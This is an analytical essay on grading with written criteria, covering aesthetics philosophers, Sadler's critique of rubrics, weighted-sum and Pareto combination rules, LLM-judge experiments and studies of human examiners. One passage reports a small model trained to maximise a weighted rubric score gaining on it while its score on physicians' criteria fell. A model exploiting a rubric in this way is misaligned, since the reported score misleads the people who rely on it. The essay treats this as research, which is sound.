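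Sibley later gave general rules a larger role in the step from a work's aesthetic qualities to a verdict on it. In "General Criteria and Reasons in Aesthetics" (1983) he argued that some aesthetic qualities, such as grace and elegance, are in general merits, though they can harm a particular work. Comic scenes, for example, may be good in themselves and still weaken a tragedy. The American philosopher Monroe Beardsley had gone further, arguing that exactly three qualities make a work aesthetically good: unity, intensity and complexity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Judgment* (2003) replies that even if intensity is always good, there are no laws about what makes a work intense. Many rubrics likewise name a merit without giving rules for what produces it. Agreeing that clarity is a merit in a patient leaflet doesn't help a judge who can't tell whether the leaflet is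 clear.

Hume and Kant held that judgements of beauty rest on a feeling of pleasure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers this as a plausible explanation for why there are no laws at the lower level. A description of an object and a person's pleasure in it are subject to different constraints, so no rule connects them neatly. If this explanation is right, it may not extend far into grading, because an examiner can see that a legal memo is coherent without enjoying it.

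### How critics get others to see

In "Critical Communication" (1949), Arnold Isenberg argued that critics give reasons to help readers see a painting's qualities, even if those reasons don't prove that the painting is good. One of his examples is a critic who says that the outline of the figures in El Greco's *The Burial of Count Orgaz* rises and falls like a wave. The critic is telling readers where to look, so that they see for themselves a quality that the words alone could not have conveyed. The critic isn't relying on a principle that wavy outlines are good, since plenty of bad pictures have them.

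Criteria can work the same way. The question "Does the opening frighten the reader?" may be useful to a nurse because it prompts her to return to the first paragraph, even if nobody adds up her answers.

According to Sibley, critics point out ordinary features that people have missed, such as the tiny figure of Icarus in Bruegel's painting. They also name the quality they want people to see, use metaphors, and ask how a picture would look if one yellow were lighter. They repeat themselves, vary their words and gesture. Parents and teachers use much the same methods when they first teach children words like "graceful", beginning with striking things such as roses and sunsets. A senior nurse could train a junior this way by putting two openings side by side and asking her to read each as if she had been diagnosed an hour ago.

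But a persistent critic can also talk people into seeing what isn't there. Sibley thinks it makes no sense to ask how talking gets people to see an aesthetic quality, any more than to ask how holding a book in a good light gets them to see that it is red. An examiner, though, needs to know whether the trainee has learned to see the quality or only to agree that it is there. The senior nurse could find out by giving her junior new pages without comment, some with altered openings, and checking whether the junior's answers change when the openings do.

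### Can Sibley's line be drawn?

Ted Cohen objected in 1973 that Sibley had no way of sorting words by whether people need taste to apply them. People with normal eyesight and no special sensitivity can tell a graceful line from a clumsy one if the difference is large enough. It would be absurd to deny that "graceful" is an aesthetic term, so needing taste isn't what makes a term aesthetic.

Sibley had partly anticipated this. He wrote in a footnote that it would be more correct to speak of a word's use as an aesthetic term, since many words have other uses. He also held that sensitivity comes in degrees. Most people can call a bright canvas lively, but far fewer can pick out the one that is really vibrant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly treats aesthetic judgements as the better starting point and defines aesthetic words by their role in expressing them. On either approach,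 an easy case of "graceful" is not a problem.

These replies defend the distinction against Cohen's examples but make it less informative. If some uses of "graceful" take taste and others don't, we need a way to tell them apart that doesn't rely only on who gets them right. For grading, though, who gets them right is the useful thing to know. The clinic can give the same pages to experienced nurses and office staff and compare their answers with patients' reactions, one criterion at a time. It might find that anyone can judge whether the worst pages are frightening, but only the nurses can judge the rest.

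### Polanyi and McDowell on what rules leave out

Michael Polanyi extended the point beyond art. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958) he compared wine tasting with medical diagnosis and argued that people pass on both skills by example. He describes a medical student taking a course on reading chest X-rays. At first the student sees only ribs, a heart and some blotches, and the radiologist's remarks sound made up. After some weeks of listening and looking, he begins to see the lungs, and then the signs of disease in them. He comes to understand the radiologist's words as he learns to see what they describe, so he needs the words, but reading them in a textbook without the films would be useless.

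Polanyi also gives the example of cycling. A rider who begins to fall to one side steers towards that side, and a formula gives how sharply they must turn for a given speed and angle of lean. Hardly any cyclist knows the formula, and knowing it wouldn't keep a beginner upright. The example supports Polanyi's claim that people learn things through practice that they can't learn from precepts, but it also shows that a skill people can't put into words may still follow a rule that someone else can write down.

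John McDowell makes a stronger claim about moral judgement. In "Virtue and Reason" (1979), he argues that however carefully someone writes down what virtue requires, cases will turn up in which applying the rules mechanically seems wrong. A kind person has a reliable sensitivity to what a situation calls for, which McDowell compares to perception. He uses Wittgenstein's discussion of rules to answer those who think a judgement must be arbitrary if there is no formula behind it. Even when we continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, no statement of the rule forces us to write 1,002 after 1,000, since someone could always interpret the statement differently. We continue the series in the same way because we share training and a sense of what counts as the same.

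This reply shows that a judgement can be correct without a formula, but it doesn't show that a formula is impossible, because it applies equally to adding 2, which a pocket calculator does by formula. To rule out a formula, McDowell needs the claim that exceptions will always turn up, and he supports that claim mainly by appealing to its plausibility.

In a later paper, "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981), McDowell suggests that the things an evaluative word applies to may have nothing in common that an outsider could recognise. Someone who didn't understand why frightening a patient matters might study a hundred frightening pages and still be unable to pick out the next one. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith objected in "Ethical Particularism and Patterns" (2000) that we all learn these words from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases, which would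 be a mystery if the examples had no pattern in common. McDowell's defenders can answer that only people who share the concern can see the pattern. But that changes the claim to one about who can find the pattern, which is easier to test than the claim that there isn't one.

### Sadler's case against preset criteria

The most detailed application of these ideas to marking comes from an Australian educational researcher. Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, considers essays, designs, performances and other student work with no single correct answer. He asks what happens when a teacher announces a fixed list of criteria, scores each one separately and combines the scores. His thesis is that even if nobody made mistakes, this would give many works a different grade from the one a good holistic judgement would give. He lists six anomalies:

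1. Markers don't work through the criteria one at a time. They form a view of the whole while noting particular points, and fill in the scores afterwards. Some choose a total first and share it out among the criteria.
2. The computed grade and the overall impression conflict. A brilliant work isn't outstanding on every criterion, or a work with good scores throughout seems mediocre. Markers often adjust the scores until the total agrees with the impression, and are reluctant to tell students or colleagues.
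3. A marker notices that something missing from the list makes a work much better or worse. Counting it would break the promise that only the listed criteria matter, and leaving it out means hiding a real reason from the student.
4. Criteria that looked separate on paper run together in use. After scoring the first few, a marker may find nothing left for the others to describe.
5. Teachers use different lists for the same kind of work, and few ask whether the lists would lead to the same grades.
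6. Markers agree on the overall grade but disagree substantially about the separate criteria, so a student can't be sure what the feedback means.

Sadler developed this list in conversations with university teachers. Some teachers recognised an anomaly immediately, and others only when he described it or when it next happened to them. He doesn't say how common any of the anomalies is.

Sadler attributes them to what he calls indeterminacy, meaning that the method can't produce a fully valid grade from its own materials. Extra information can clear up an ambiguous instruction, but it doesn't remove indeterminacy. One cause is that any list is a small sample of the possible criteria. Published lists for written work usually have 6 to 12 criteria, but Sadler once collected more than 50 from such lists and could have collected more. The words used in the lists also change meaning with context,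 and some important qualities have no agreed name.

Other causes lie in the arithmetic. Adding scores lets a high mark on one criterion make up for a low mark on another, even when a marker thinks it shouldn't. A polished answer to the wrong question, for example, shouldn't get credit for its polish. Simple addition also ignores the effects that criteria have in combination. In explanation B, the plain wording and the mistake about the tablets matter together. Six criteria form 15 pairs and 42 larger groups, any of which might matter in the same way.

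Sadler thinks that writing more and narrower criteria makes things worse. Anyone who divides a work into parts must then recover the connections between them, which gets harder as the number of parts grows. A leaflet could pass separate checks on every sentence, every heading and the order of the topics and still leave a patient with no idea what to do. A more elaborate rule for combining the criteria might restore the connections in principle, but he doubts that anyone could write or use one. Adding a criterion for overall quality doesn't help much either, because it double-counts what the other criteria cover.

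He does propose a test for whether a list is good enough. People should try to find or write an outstanding work that doesn't excel on all the criteria, and a poor work that does. If they fail at both, the list is sufficient. The clinic could easily run the second part of the test by offering a small prize for the worst page that gets full marks.

Sadler doesn't recommend going back to traditional holistic marking, which suffers from markers' tiredness and prejudice, the influence of the work marked just before, and standards that drift over a long pile of scripts. He wants teachers to train students to judge. Students would read many of their classmates' answers to a task, along with an anonymous answer by the teacher, judge each as a whole, and only then write down their reasons. Criteria would emerge from the answers they read. They would discover that many answers don't address the task,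 that very different answers can deserve the same grade, and that a polished answer can fail to work as a whole. The ultimate aim is for students to judge their own work while they can still change it.

This seems a good way to teach, and it is close to what critics do on Isenberg's and Sibley's accounts. The argument that holistic grades are more valid is weaker. Sadler says that a holistic judgement can take in more, and that the fuller picture is truer. But it can also take in irrelevant things, such as handwriting or an opinion the marker shares, so when the overall impression conflicts with the total score, the impression may be wrong. Sadler concedes that only other subjective judgements can check a holistic grade, so his comparison has no independent way to show which grade is right.

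He also says the argument doesn't apply to some work. If an engineering task asks for a procedure that is correct, fast and robust, and nothing else matters, then "quality" means only those three criteria, and tests can measure them.

### Not yet codified, or not codifiable?

Sadler distinguishes between criteria that nobody has yet put into words and criteria that nobody could. His evidence mostly concerns the first kind. In many of his examples the marker can name the quality missing from the list, so the teacher could add it next year. He describes how critics and teachers have refined their vocabulary over time by splitting one vague criterion into several, and says this is slow in fields where new kinds of work are appearing. On the second kind, he says only that some criteria "may" be impossible to articulate, and refers to Polanyi. If one marker can't explain what is special about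 an essay, that is little reason to think nobody ever will.

Putting a criterion into words is easy. The clinic could add "frightening" to the rubric, and the aesthetic qualities Sibley discusses all have names too. He denies that anyone could replace these words with a list of ordinary features that guarantees the quality. He says that more precise names for shades and curves wouldn't help, because the quality depends on the exact combination. His examples make this believable for the short lists that people actually write, but they don't show whether a much longer list could guarantee the quality.

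In one sense, a complete list must exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that two things can't differ in an aesthetic quality unless they also differ in some ordinary feature. So for any finite collection of pages, someone who knew the answers could write a full description of each page with "frightening" or "not frightening" beside it. That list wouldn't help with the next page, so the clinic would need a formula that works on pages nobody has judged yet. Sibley already grants that a shrewd observer with no taste could frequently say the right thing, but philosophers can't work out by reflection whether "frequently" means 60 per cent of the time or 99.

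If a formula derived from the nurses' past judgements picked out frightening pages as reliably as the nurses do, the clinic could no longer say that no rule captures what its nurses see. Sibley could still say that using the formula is only guessing, and Polanyi that reading it would not make anyone a better nurse. The formula might also be too long to follow by hand or to give a writer as a reason for rejecting a page.

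## Formal analysis: when scored criteria determine which work is better

Suppose the clinic's judges notice everything they should and score everything correctly. The clinic still needs a combination rule to turn the scores into a verdict. Urmson and Hare asked whether the features of a thing entail a grade. We can use arithmetic to answer a narrower question: do correct scores, together with any information in the rubric about their importance, allow only one work to win?

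### Permitted weights

The most common combination rule is the weighted sum. Each criterion has a weight, the weights add up to 1, and a work's total is the sum of its scores multiplied by their weights. To compare works A and B, a judge needs only the differences between their scores:

D = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and xₖ is A's score on it minus B's. A wins if D is positive, and B wins if D is negative.

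Many rubrics list criteria without weights, or state only that some matter more than others, and so permit many sets of weights. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, hold that the scores determine a winner only if every permitted set of weights favours the same work. To check this, one finds the smallest and largest values D can take under those weights. If both are positive, A wins, and if both are negative, B wins. Otherwise, naming a winner requires something beyond the rubric.

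Their example is the question "How can I get to campus?" Answer A suggests walking or taking the bus and adds that walking is free. Answer B makes one short recommendation. Each answer meets two of four yes-or-no criteria.

| Criterion | A | B | First weights | Second weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names two ways to travel | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions the cost | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Recommends one option | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
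| Uses at most 12 words | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Total for A | | | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Total for B | | | 0.30 | 0.70 |

With the first weights, A wins by 0.70 to 0.30, and with the second, B wins by the same margin. If the rubric permits both sets of weights, the scores don't determine a winner, even though nobody disputes them.

A rubric can settle this case without giving exact weights. If it states that naming two ways to travel matters at least as much as recommending one, and that stating the cost matters more than brevity, then D is (w₁ − w₃) + (w₂ − w₄). The first bracket can't be negative and the second must be positive, so A wins whatever the exact weights are. But a limit on the weights settles the case only if it determines the sign of D. If the rubric states only that naming two ways to travel is the most important criterion, w₁ to w₄ could be 0.40, 0.05, 0.30 and 0.25, and B would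 win by 0.55 to 0.45.

Adding a limit on the weights never changes a winner that the scores had already determined, because every set of weights still allowed was allowed before. It can determine the winner in further cases, but not between two works with identical scores, since D is then zero under any weights.

### The strict Pareto rule

Suppose a rubric gives every criterion some weight but doesn't specify how much. A work is then certain to win only if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. This is the strict Pareto rule. If each work is ahead on some criterion, a judge can make either one win by putting nearly all the weight on a criterion where it is ahead. Of the clinic's two pages, explanation A is ahead on accuracy and explanation B on clarity and tone, so neither wins under this rule.

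Conflicts become more likely as criteria are added. With five criteria, on each of which A is ahead, B is ahead or the two are level, there are 243 possible patterns. Under the Pareto rule, 62 of these have a winner, one is an exact tie and the other 180 are conflicts. With ten criteria, under 4 per cent of the patterns have a winner. A clinic that splits its three criteria into thirty yes-or-no questions may therefore find it harder to determine the winner, even though each question is easier to answer.

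Conflicts are less common in practice than these counts suggest. Pan and colleagues applied the rule to 30,425 comparisons from HUMAINE, a collection in which people compared AI models on four criteria and overall. Only 30 of the 81 possible patterns have a Pareto winner, but 78 per cent of the comparisons had one. Models that are better in one way are often better in others, and the halo effect may also have pulled each person's four scores in the same direction. When a comparison had both a Pareto winner and an overall favourite, the two differed in only 0.9 per cent of cases.

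The researchers then required each criterion to have a weight between 0.20 and 0.40. This settles any conflict in which three criteria favour one model and one favours the other, because the three together weigh at least 0.60. It does not settle every conflict in which two criteria favour one model, one favours the other and the fourth is tied, because two weights of 0.20 can exactly balance one of 0.40. The limit settled another 756 comparisons, but the people's overall verdicts went the other way in 3.9 per cent of those that had an overall favourite.

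In 238 of the 756 comparisons, the losing work scored higher only on trust, ethics and safety. Under another version of the limits on the weights, that criterion could weigh as much as 0.55, enough to outweigh the other three combined, and those 238 comparisons became undecided again. Both versions are reasonable, and the scores give no basis for choosing between them.

### When a weighted sum is the wrong form

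The clinic gave explanation A 5 for accuracy, 3 for clarity and 2 for tone, and gave B 3, 5 and 5. It could combine these scores by a rule other than adding them, and different rules give different verdicts.

| Combination rule | Winner |
|---|---|
| Add the scores | B, 13 to 10 |
| Add the scores, counting accuracy three times | A, 20 to 19 |
| Compare each page's lowest score | B, 3 to 2 |
| Compare accuracy, using the other scores only to break a tie | A, 5 to 3 |
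| Reject pages below 4 for accuracy, then add | A, the only page left |
| Strict Pareto rule | Neither |

A weighted sum can reproduce some of the other rules. If every criterion is a yes-or-no question, giving accuracy more than half the total weight ensures that any accurate page beats any inaccurate one. But a weighted sum can't make the value of one criterion depend on another. Suppose the clinic wants a kind tone to raise the score of an accurate page but not of an inaccurate one. A weighted sum adds the same amount for kindness to both pages, so no weight can produce this result. Multiplication can. If accuracy and kindness each score 0 or 1, the formula accuracy × (1 + 0.5 × kindness) gives 1.5 to an accurate, kind page, 1 to an accurate, unkind one, and 0 to any inaccurate page.

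Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, distinguish two ways criteria can depend on one another. One criterion may be a prerequisite for another. For example, an answer shouldn't get full credit for using evidence if its facts are wrong. A criterion may also apply only in certain circumstances. A penalty for leaving out a medical caution makes sense only if the answer gives medical advice. A plain weighted sum ignores both relations, so it can give credit or impose a penalty that the rubric's author never intended, even when each criterion is scored correctly.

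Their own rule reduces such credit gradually. A judge first estimates the probability p that an answer meets a criterion. The rule then multiplies p by a factor for each prerequisite:

adjusted p = p × [q + (1 − q) × λ]

Here q is the probability that the answer meets the prerequisite, and λ is the share of credit it keeps if it doesn't. The researchers set λ at 0.6 for weak prerequisites, 0.2 for strong ones and 0 where the criterion wouldn't apply. Suppose a judge is 90 per cent sure that a page is kind but only 25 per cent sure that it is accurate, and the clinic makes accuracy a strong prerequisite for kindness. The credit for kindness falls from 0.90 to 0.90 × (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2) = 0.36.

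Lv and colleagues compared this gradual rule with a plain weighted sum and with a hard gate, which removes all credit for a criterion when its prerequisite fails. They used each rule to train two small language models, then tested the models on medical, writing and legal tasks. For one model, average scores were 66.4 with the plain sum, 64.0 with the hard gate and 72.6 with the gradual rule, and the rules ranked in the same order for the other model. The hard gate did worse than ignoring prerequisites altogether, even though it seems the most faithful way to apply a strict prerequisite. Lv and colleagues consider hard gates brittle when judges make mistakes, since a single wrong "no" on a prerequisite removes all the credit that depends on it. This problem would not arise if every score were correct, so the best combination rule can depend on how accurate the scoring is, as well as on what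 the clinic values.

Another option is to group the criteria and give credit for a group only when the work meets every criterion in it. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) edited a model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how the total score changed. Under a weighted sum, naming a specific item without discussing it raised the total by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. An answer could therefore lose the advice the patient most needed and still score higher by mentioning an extra item. With the same criteria in groups, naming the item lowered the total by 0.3.

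Grouping the criteria didn't fix everything, because deleting the key advice still lowered the score by only 0.8 points. The researchers then rewrote each group as a short description ending in a failure clause, which cancels all of the group's credit if a response does something such as delaying urgent care. With this change, deleting the advice lowered the score by 2.2 points. Recommending a needless high-risk test lowered it by 5.8 points, though under the weighted sum it had carried no penalty.

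The same problem appeared when the researchers trained a small model to maximise a weighted sum. Its score on the kind of criteria used in training rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on separate criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss. With the rewritten groups, the score reached 36.8, still well below the initial 54.1, so the combination rule explains only part of the fall. Another language model assigned all these scores, including those on the physicians' criteria.

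Grouping has its own drawback. A page that meets nine of a group's ten criteria gets the same credit as a page that meets none, so the rule doesn't distinguish a near miss from a complete failure. The groups also still need weights, because the total is a weighted sum of the groups.

### Do LLM judges notice when a rubric leaves the winner open?

Pan and colleagues built TradeoffBench to test whether language models withhold a verdict when the scores don't determine which answer is better. A program generated simple tasks, such as comparing two numbers or converting units, with several answers to each. It scored each answer yes or no on whether it was correct, complete, in the right format and short enough, and whether it contained a required word. A program could check all five criteria, so nobody had to judge whether an answer met them. Of the 4,200 pairs of answers, 2,566 had a Pareto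 winner (an answer at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one), 289 were tied on all five, and 1,345 were conflicts, in which each answer was better on at least one criterion.

In the main test, the models received the strict Pareto rule and five entries, each stating whether a criterion favoured A, B or neither, but not the answers themselves. The instructions required them to reply "underdetermined" to any conflict and banned weights, priorities and majority votes. Six openly available models, running without step-by-step reasoning, handled every tie and every pair with a Pareto winner correctly. However, they all picked winners in some of the conflicts, at rates from 9 per cent for Mistral Small 24B to 81 per cent for GLM-4-9B.

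The researchers swapped the labels A and B and ran the test again. In 577 cases a model picked the same answer both times, and it always chose the one that was ahead on more criteria, even though the instructions had banned majority voting. Not all the unsupported winners came from counting criteria, however. GLM-4-9B chose whichever answer was labelled A in both runs for 766 of the 1,345 conflicts, so most of its verdicts reflected position bias.

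Reasoning almost eliminated the problem. Three models, two of them from the original six, judged all 180 conflicting patterns in both orders, with the scores in three formats and three runs of each. With reasoning enabled, they broke the rule twice in 9,720 judgements. In one case the model overlooked an entry, and in the other it recognised a four-to-one conflict but still named the majority's choice. With reasoning disabled, the results depended heavily on the format. Qwen3-8B picked unsupported winners in 79 per cent of conflicts when given a list of labels and in 8 per cent when given a table. The original failures therefore reflect how those models were run more than a lasting limit of LLM judges.

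Applying a stated rule to a list of scores is easier than ordinary judging, where the judge reads the answers themselves and often has no rule for conflicts. The researchers gave GPT-6.1-sol, a frontier reasoning model, the full text of 200 of the conflicting pairs, each in both orders. With the Pareto rule in its instructions, the model named no winner in any of the 400 presentations. Without a rule, it named a winner in 176 presentations, although its own scores showed a conflict every time. In 119 of those 176, it gave no reason for preferring one set of strengths to the other.

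Naming a winner can be reasonable here, since someone who asks which answer is better usually wants a choice, and a sensible judge may have good grounds for one. But a reader who sees only the rubric and the verdict would assume that the rubric led to the verdict. If the clinic's judge prefers explanation B and doesn't mention that it let tone outweigh accuracy, nobody has the chance to object. The comparison between the two sets of instructions is also imperfect, because they differ in the required reply format as well as the rule.

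### The same rule with different people's scores

GPT-6.1-sol did less well with more open-ended answers. Pan and colleagues took 23 pairs of chatbot answers from MultiPref, where four people had compared each pair on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. In these pairs, all four agreed which answer was ahead on each criterion, and the criteria conflicted. The model scored the answers on each criterion itself and was told to follow the Pareto rule, but it named a winner in 16 of 45 usable replies. In each of the 16, its own scores contained no conflict, so it had applied the rule correctly to scores that differed from the raters'.

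The researchers then removed language models from the test. MultiPref's raters also gave an overall preference, so the researchers applied the Pareto rule to each person's three criterion scores and checked whether the winner matched that person's overall preference. The winner and the preference differed in 0.6 per cent of 2,707 judgements. When the researchers replaced the person's criterion scores with the average of the other three raters' scores, and changed nothing else, the figure rose to 28.8 per cent. Using a single other rater's scores produced a similar rise, so averaging was not the cause.

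One explanation is that the raters saw different things in the same answers. If so, a rule that fits each rater almost perfectly can still give the wrong result for that rater when someone else supplies the scores. Another is that the raters, like some of Sadler's markers, may have chosen criterion scores to fit an overall preference. A rater who likes answer A and therefore marks it as more helpful, truthful and harmless will always agree with the Pareto rule, and the 0.6 per cent would show only that raters are consistent with themselves. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. In either case, assuming that "the scores are correct" hides much of the disagreement, because these raters often gave the same answers different scores.

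### A theorem about finite rubrics

The results so far concern rubrics that contain the right criteria. *CARMO* (Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues, 2024) proves that any fixed, finite list of criteria can fail to predict quality. It treats each criterion as a function that gives a number to every possible answer, and the true quality of an answer as another such function, R. For any such list, there is some R that has no correlation with any weighted sum of the criteria, so even the best weights predict R no better than giving every answer the average grade.

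The proof represents functions as directions in space, with uncorrelated functions at right angles to one another. Weighted combinations of n criteria span at most n dimensions. The space of all possible ways to grade answers has more dimensions than that, so it contains at least one direction at right angles to every criterion on the list. Taking R to be that direction proves the result.

Suppose the clinic has four pages, one for each combination of accurate or inaccurate and kind or unkind, and scores each page +1 or −1 on each criterion. Let R be accuracy × kindness.

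| Page | Accuracy | Kindness | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, kind | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Accurate, unkind | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Inaccurate, kind | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Inaccurate, unkind | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The average R is zero whether pages are accurate or inaccurate, and whether they are kind or unkind. No weighted sum of the two criteria therefore correlates with R.

But the two criteria together determine R, and the clinic could calculate it by multiplying their scores. The theorem covers only weighted sums, so a different way of combining the same criteria can avoid the problem. R is also a strange standard that nobody uses to grade leaflets, since it ranks a page that misinforms patients rudely as highly as one that informs them kindly. The proof shows that for every list of criteria, there is some standard that a weighted sum can't reproduce, but it gives no reason to expect that any person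 or institution holds that standard.

The theorem shows that every list misses some standard, but it may be a different standard for each list. If the clinic knows what it wants from a leaflet, the theorem doesn't rule out a short list that captures this well. It is a stronger objection to using one list for leaflets, legal memos and poems, since the standards for such different work are more likely to diverge from any single list. Even then, how far they diverge depends on the actual standards.

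Chen and colleagues, in their survey of rubrics for language models, draw a much stronger conclusion from the theorem. They write that as tasks become more diverse, the probability that a fixed rubric matches the true standard approaches zero, however carefully someone designs it. The proof contains no probabilities. Their conclusion would require stating how likely each standard is, which Gupta and colleagues don't attempt. Gupta and colleagues present the theorem as an insight into how fixed criteria can fail, and say that it doesn't refute the performance of such criteria in complex real settings.

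As a remedy, Gupta and colleagues propose having a model write new criteria for each question. This may well help, because criteria for a question about diabetes can mention blood sugar. But the theorem doesn't specifically support it. A model that writes criteria and then scores answers against them still gives each answer a number, and by the same geometric argument, there is a standard uncorrelated with those numbers. New criteria help only if the model that writes them has some information about the standard they are meant to reflect. Gupta and colleagues present their claim that adapting the criteria avoids the failure as an informal conjecture.

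People's actual judgements are a better guide to whether short lists capture their standards. In HUMAINE, when each of the four criteria either favoured the same response or was tied, people almost never preferred the other response overall, so whatever they valued was substantially correlated with the list. Preferences were harder to predict when criteria conflicted. Pan and colleagues tried to infer how 80 MultiPref raters weighted the criteria from up to four earlier choices each, using only pairs on which a rater's own criterion scores conflicted. The inferred limits on the weights were enough to predict a winner in 110 further comparisons. The rater had an overall preference in 106 of these, and in 16 of them it was for the other response. For two raters, no set of weights fitted even the few earlier choices. They may have been inconsistent, or they may have been using a standard that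 isn't a weighted sum.

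## Studies of human examiners who mark with written criteria

Professional examiners often give the same piece of work different marks. Researchers have been measuring these differences since the 1880s, long before most examiners had a rubric.

### Disagreement before rubrics

For "The Statistics of Examinations" (1888), the economist Francis Edgeworth had 28 experienced examiners mark the same piece of Latin prose. Their marks ranged from 45 to 100 out of 100. Edgeworth treated the marks as an astronomer treats repeated measurements of a star's position. He took the average as the best estimate of the work's worth and each examiner's distance from it as an error. If he was right, an institution could solve the problem of disagreement between examiners by averaging more marks.

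In 1912 Daniel Starch and Edward Elliott reported a study in which 142 American high school teachers marked copies of the same two English papers. The marks for one paper ranged from about 50 to the high 90s. To see whether the subject explained this spread, they repeated the study with a geometry paper, and the marks ranged from 28 to over 90. Geometry has right answers, but the teachers had no common scheme for how many marks to deduct for a gap in a proof or an untidy page.

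Paul Diederich, John French and Sydell Carlton, of the American testing organisation ETS, looked for the cause of such disagreement in "Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability" (1961). They asked 53 readers from six occupations, including English teachers, lawyers and business executives, to sort 300 essays by new college students into nine piles by general merit. The readers had no criteria to follow. Between them, they put 101 of the essays in all nine piles and every essay in at least five.

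The researchers then used factor analysis, a statistical method, to look for groups of readers whose grades tended to rise and fall together, and found five. Judging by the comments readers had written on the essays, each group cared most about a different quality: ideas, organisation, correct grammar and spelling, choice of words, or a lively personal style.

If readers disagree because they value different qualities, the average mark depends on who is on the panel, so averaging more marks won't produce a true mark. A panel with more readers who prioritise grammar will pick different winners. A rubric may reduce this disagreement by listing the qualities and fixing their weights. Diederich later drew up such a scale for schools, with ideas and organisation counting double. But the scale doesn't help when two readers agree that organisation matters and disagree about whether a particular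 essay is well organised.

### What reviews of rubrics found

Anders Jonsson and Gunilla Svingby reviewed 75 studies of rubrics in "The Use of Scoring Rubrics" (2007). In most of the results they collected on exact agreement, markers gave the same score between 55 and 75 per cent of the time. They concluded that rubrics can make scoring more reliable, especially if the rubric is analytic, written for the particular task, and accompanied by examples of marked work or training for the markers. They did not find that using a rubric makes scores valid. Reddy and Andrade report in "A Review of Rubric Use in Higher Education" (2010) that rubrics can lead markers to "a relatively common interpretation" of students' work, but they ask for more rigorous methods and more attention to validity.

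The condition about examples and training makes it hard to tell how much the written criteria contribute. Suppose the clinic gives its nurses a rubric and a sample page for each tone score, then has them mark ten pages together and discuss their differences. If they agree more afterwards, the rubric may have helped, but they may also have learned from the sample pages or adopted the views of the most senior nurse. To separate these effects, the clinic would need to give some nurses only the rubric and others only the training.

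Jonsson and Svingby also noted that scores depend heavily on which sample works people choose to illustrate the levels. If a different sample essay changes what counts as a 4 while the wording stays the same, then the sample partly sets the standard that people attribute to the criteria. Jönsson and Prins (2019), in *Transparency in Assessment*, describe a view that explicit criteria are only "the tip of the iceberg" and that the rest of the standard lies in professional practice. They recommend sample work, demonstrations and feedback to connect the criteria to that practice. In one study they discuss, trainee teachers analysed real situations more precisely when they used criteria, but the researchers had also guided them in using the criteria, so the effect of the criteria again can't be separated from the effect of the guidance.

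Large exam systems deliberately combine written criteria with trained judgement. In England, most pupils take GCSE exams at 16, and many take A levels at 18. Ofqual's *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026), a guide from the exams regulator, explains that examiners train with a mark scheme and must mark a sample of real answers to the required standard before they start. Most have worked as teachers, and on average they have 20 years' experience of teaching and 10 of examining. During on-screen marking, most exam boards also slip in answers that senior examiners have already marked, and can stop an examiner who gives a very different mark. The mark scheme, training, experience and supervision together produce good agreement in this system.

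### How university lecturers use criteria

In *Mark my words*, Bloxham, Boyd and Orr (2011) asked twelve lecturers at two British universities to think aloud while they graded two written assignments. The lecturers judged each assignment as a whole. Many didn't use the written criteria at all, and those who did mostly used them to refine, check or justify a grade they had already reached. This supports Sadler's claim that markers form a view of the whole work first.

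Bloxham's talk on this research, *Investigating the mismatch between the policy and practice of assessment judgement*, includes quotations from a larger set of 25 tutors. One tutor thought throughout that an essay deserved an upper second, the second-highest class of degree, and then opened the faculty's table of grade descriptions only to check whether it might be a First. Another could have listed all the criteria but saw no point, because they were "rooted in my mind".

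That tutor may be right, since a lecturer who has absorbed the criteria may apply them without looking at the page. But grades will be consistent only if lecturers have absorbed the same standards. Tutors in the study had a strong sense that they shared standards, at least within a discipline.

Bloxham, den Outer and colleagues (2016), in *Let's stop the pretence of consistent marking*, tested that belief with 24 experienced assessors from 20 British universities, six each in psychology, nursing, chemistry and history. Each assessor considered five pieces of student work near the border between an upper and a lower second.

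The researchers used the psychologist George Kelly's repertory grid technique to find out which criteria the assessors really applied. Each assessor took three of the five pieces and said how two of them were alike and different from the third. One historian, for example, contrasted a logical structure kept up "all the way through" with a loose one. That contrast became a criterion, and the assessor scored all five pieces on it from 1 to 5. The assessor repeated this with another three pieces, and at the end ranked the criteria by importance and graded the work. This historian produced seven criteria, ranking the quality of the argument and the range of knowledge joint first and good writing last.

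The assessors produced 37 different criteria between them, 13 of which came from only one person each. The official written assignment criteria included only 7 of the 18 criteria that the psychologists used, 5 of the 15 used in nursing, and 7 of the 18 used in history.

Assessors who used the same criterion often disagreed about how well a piece of work met it. The researchers took the 17 criteria that at least four assessors in a subject had used, which gave 85 combinations of a criterion and a piece of work. All the assessors gave roughly similar scores in only 9 of these combinations, and the scores covered the whole range from 1 to 5 in 42. One assessor gave a psychology essay the best possible score for how well it developed its argument, while two others gave it the worst.

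Five of the six psychologists ranked the essays as follows, where an equals sign marks a tie. The sixth entered no marks.

| Essay | Assessor 1 | Assessor 2 | Assessor 3 | Assessor 4 | Assessor 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4= | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2= |
| C | 2 | 4 | 5 | 4= | 1 |
| D | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| E | 4= | 3 | 1 | 4= | 2= |

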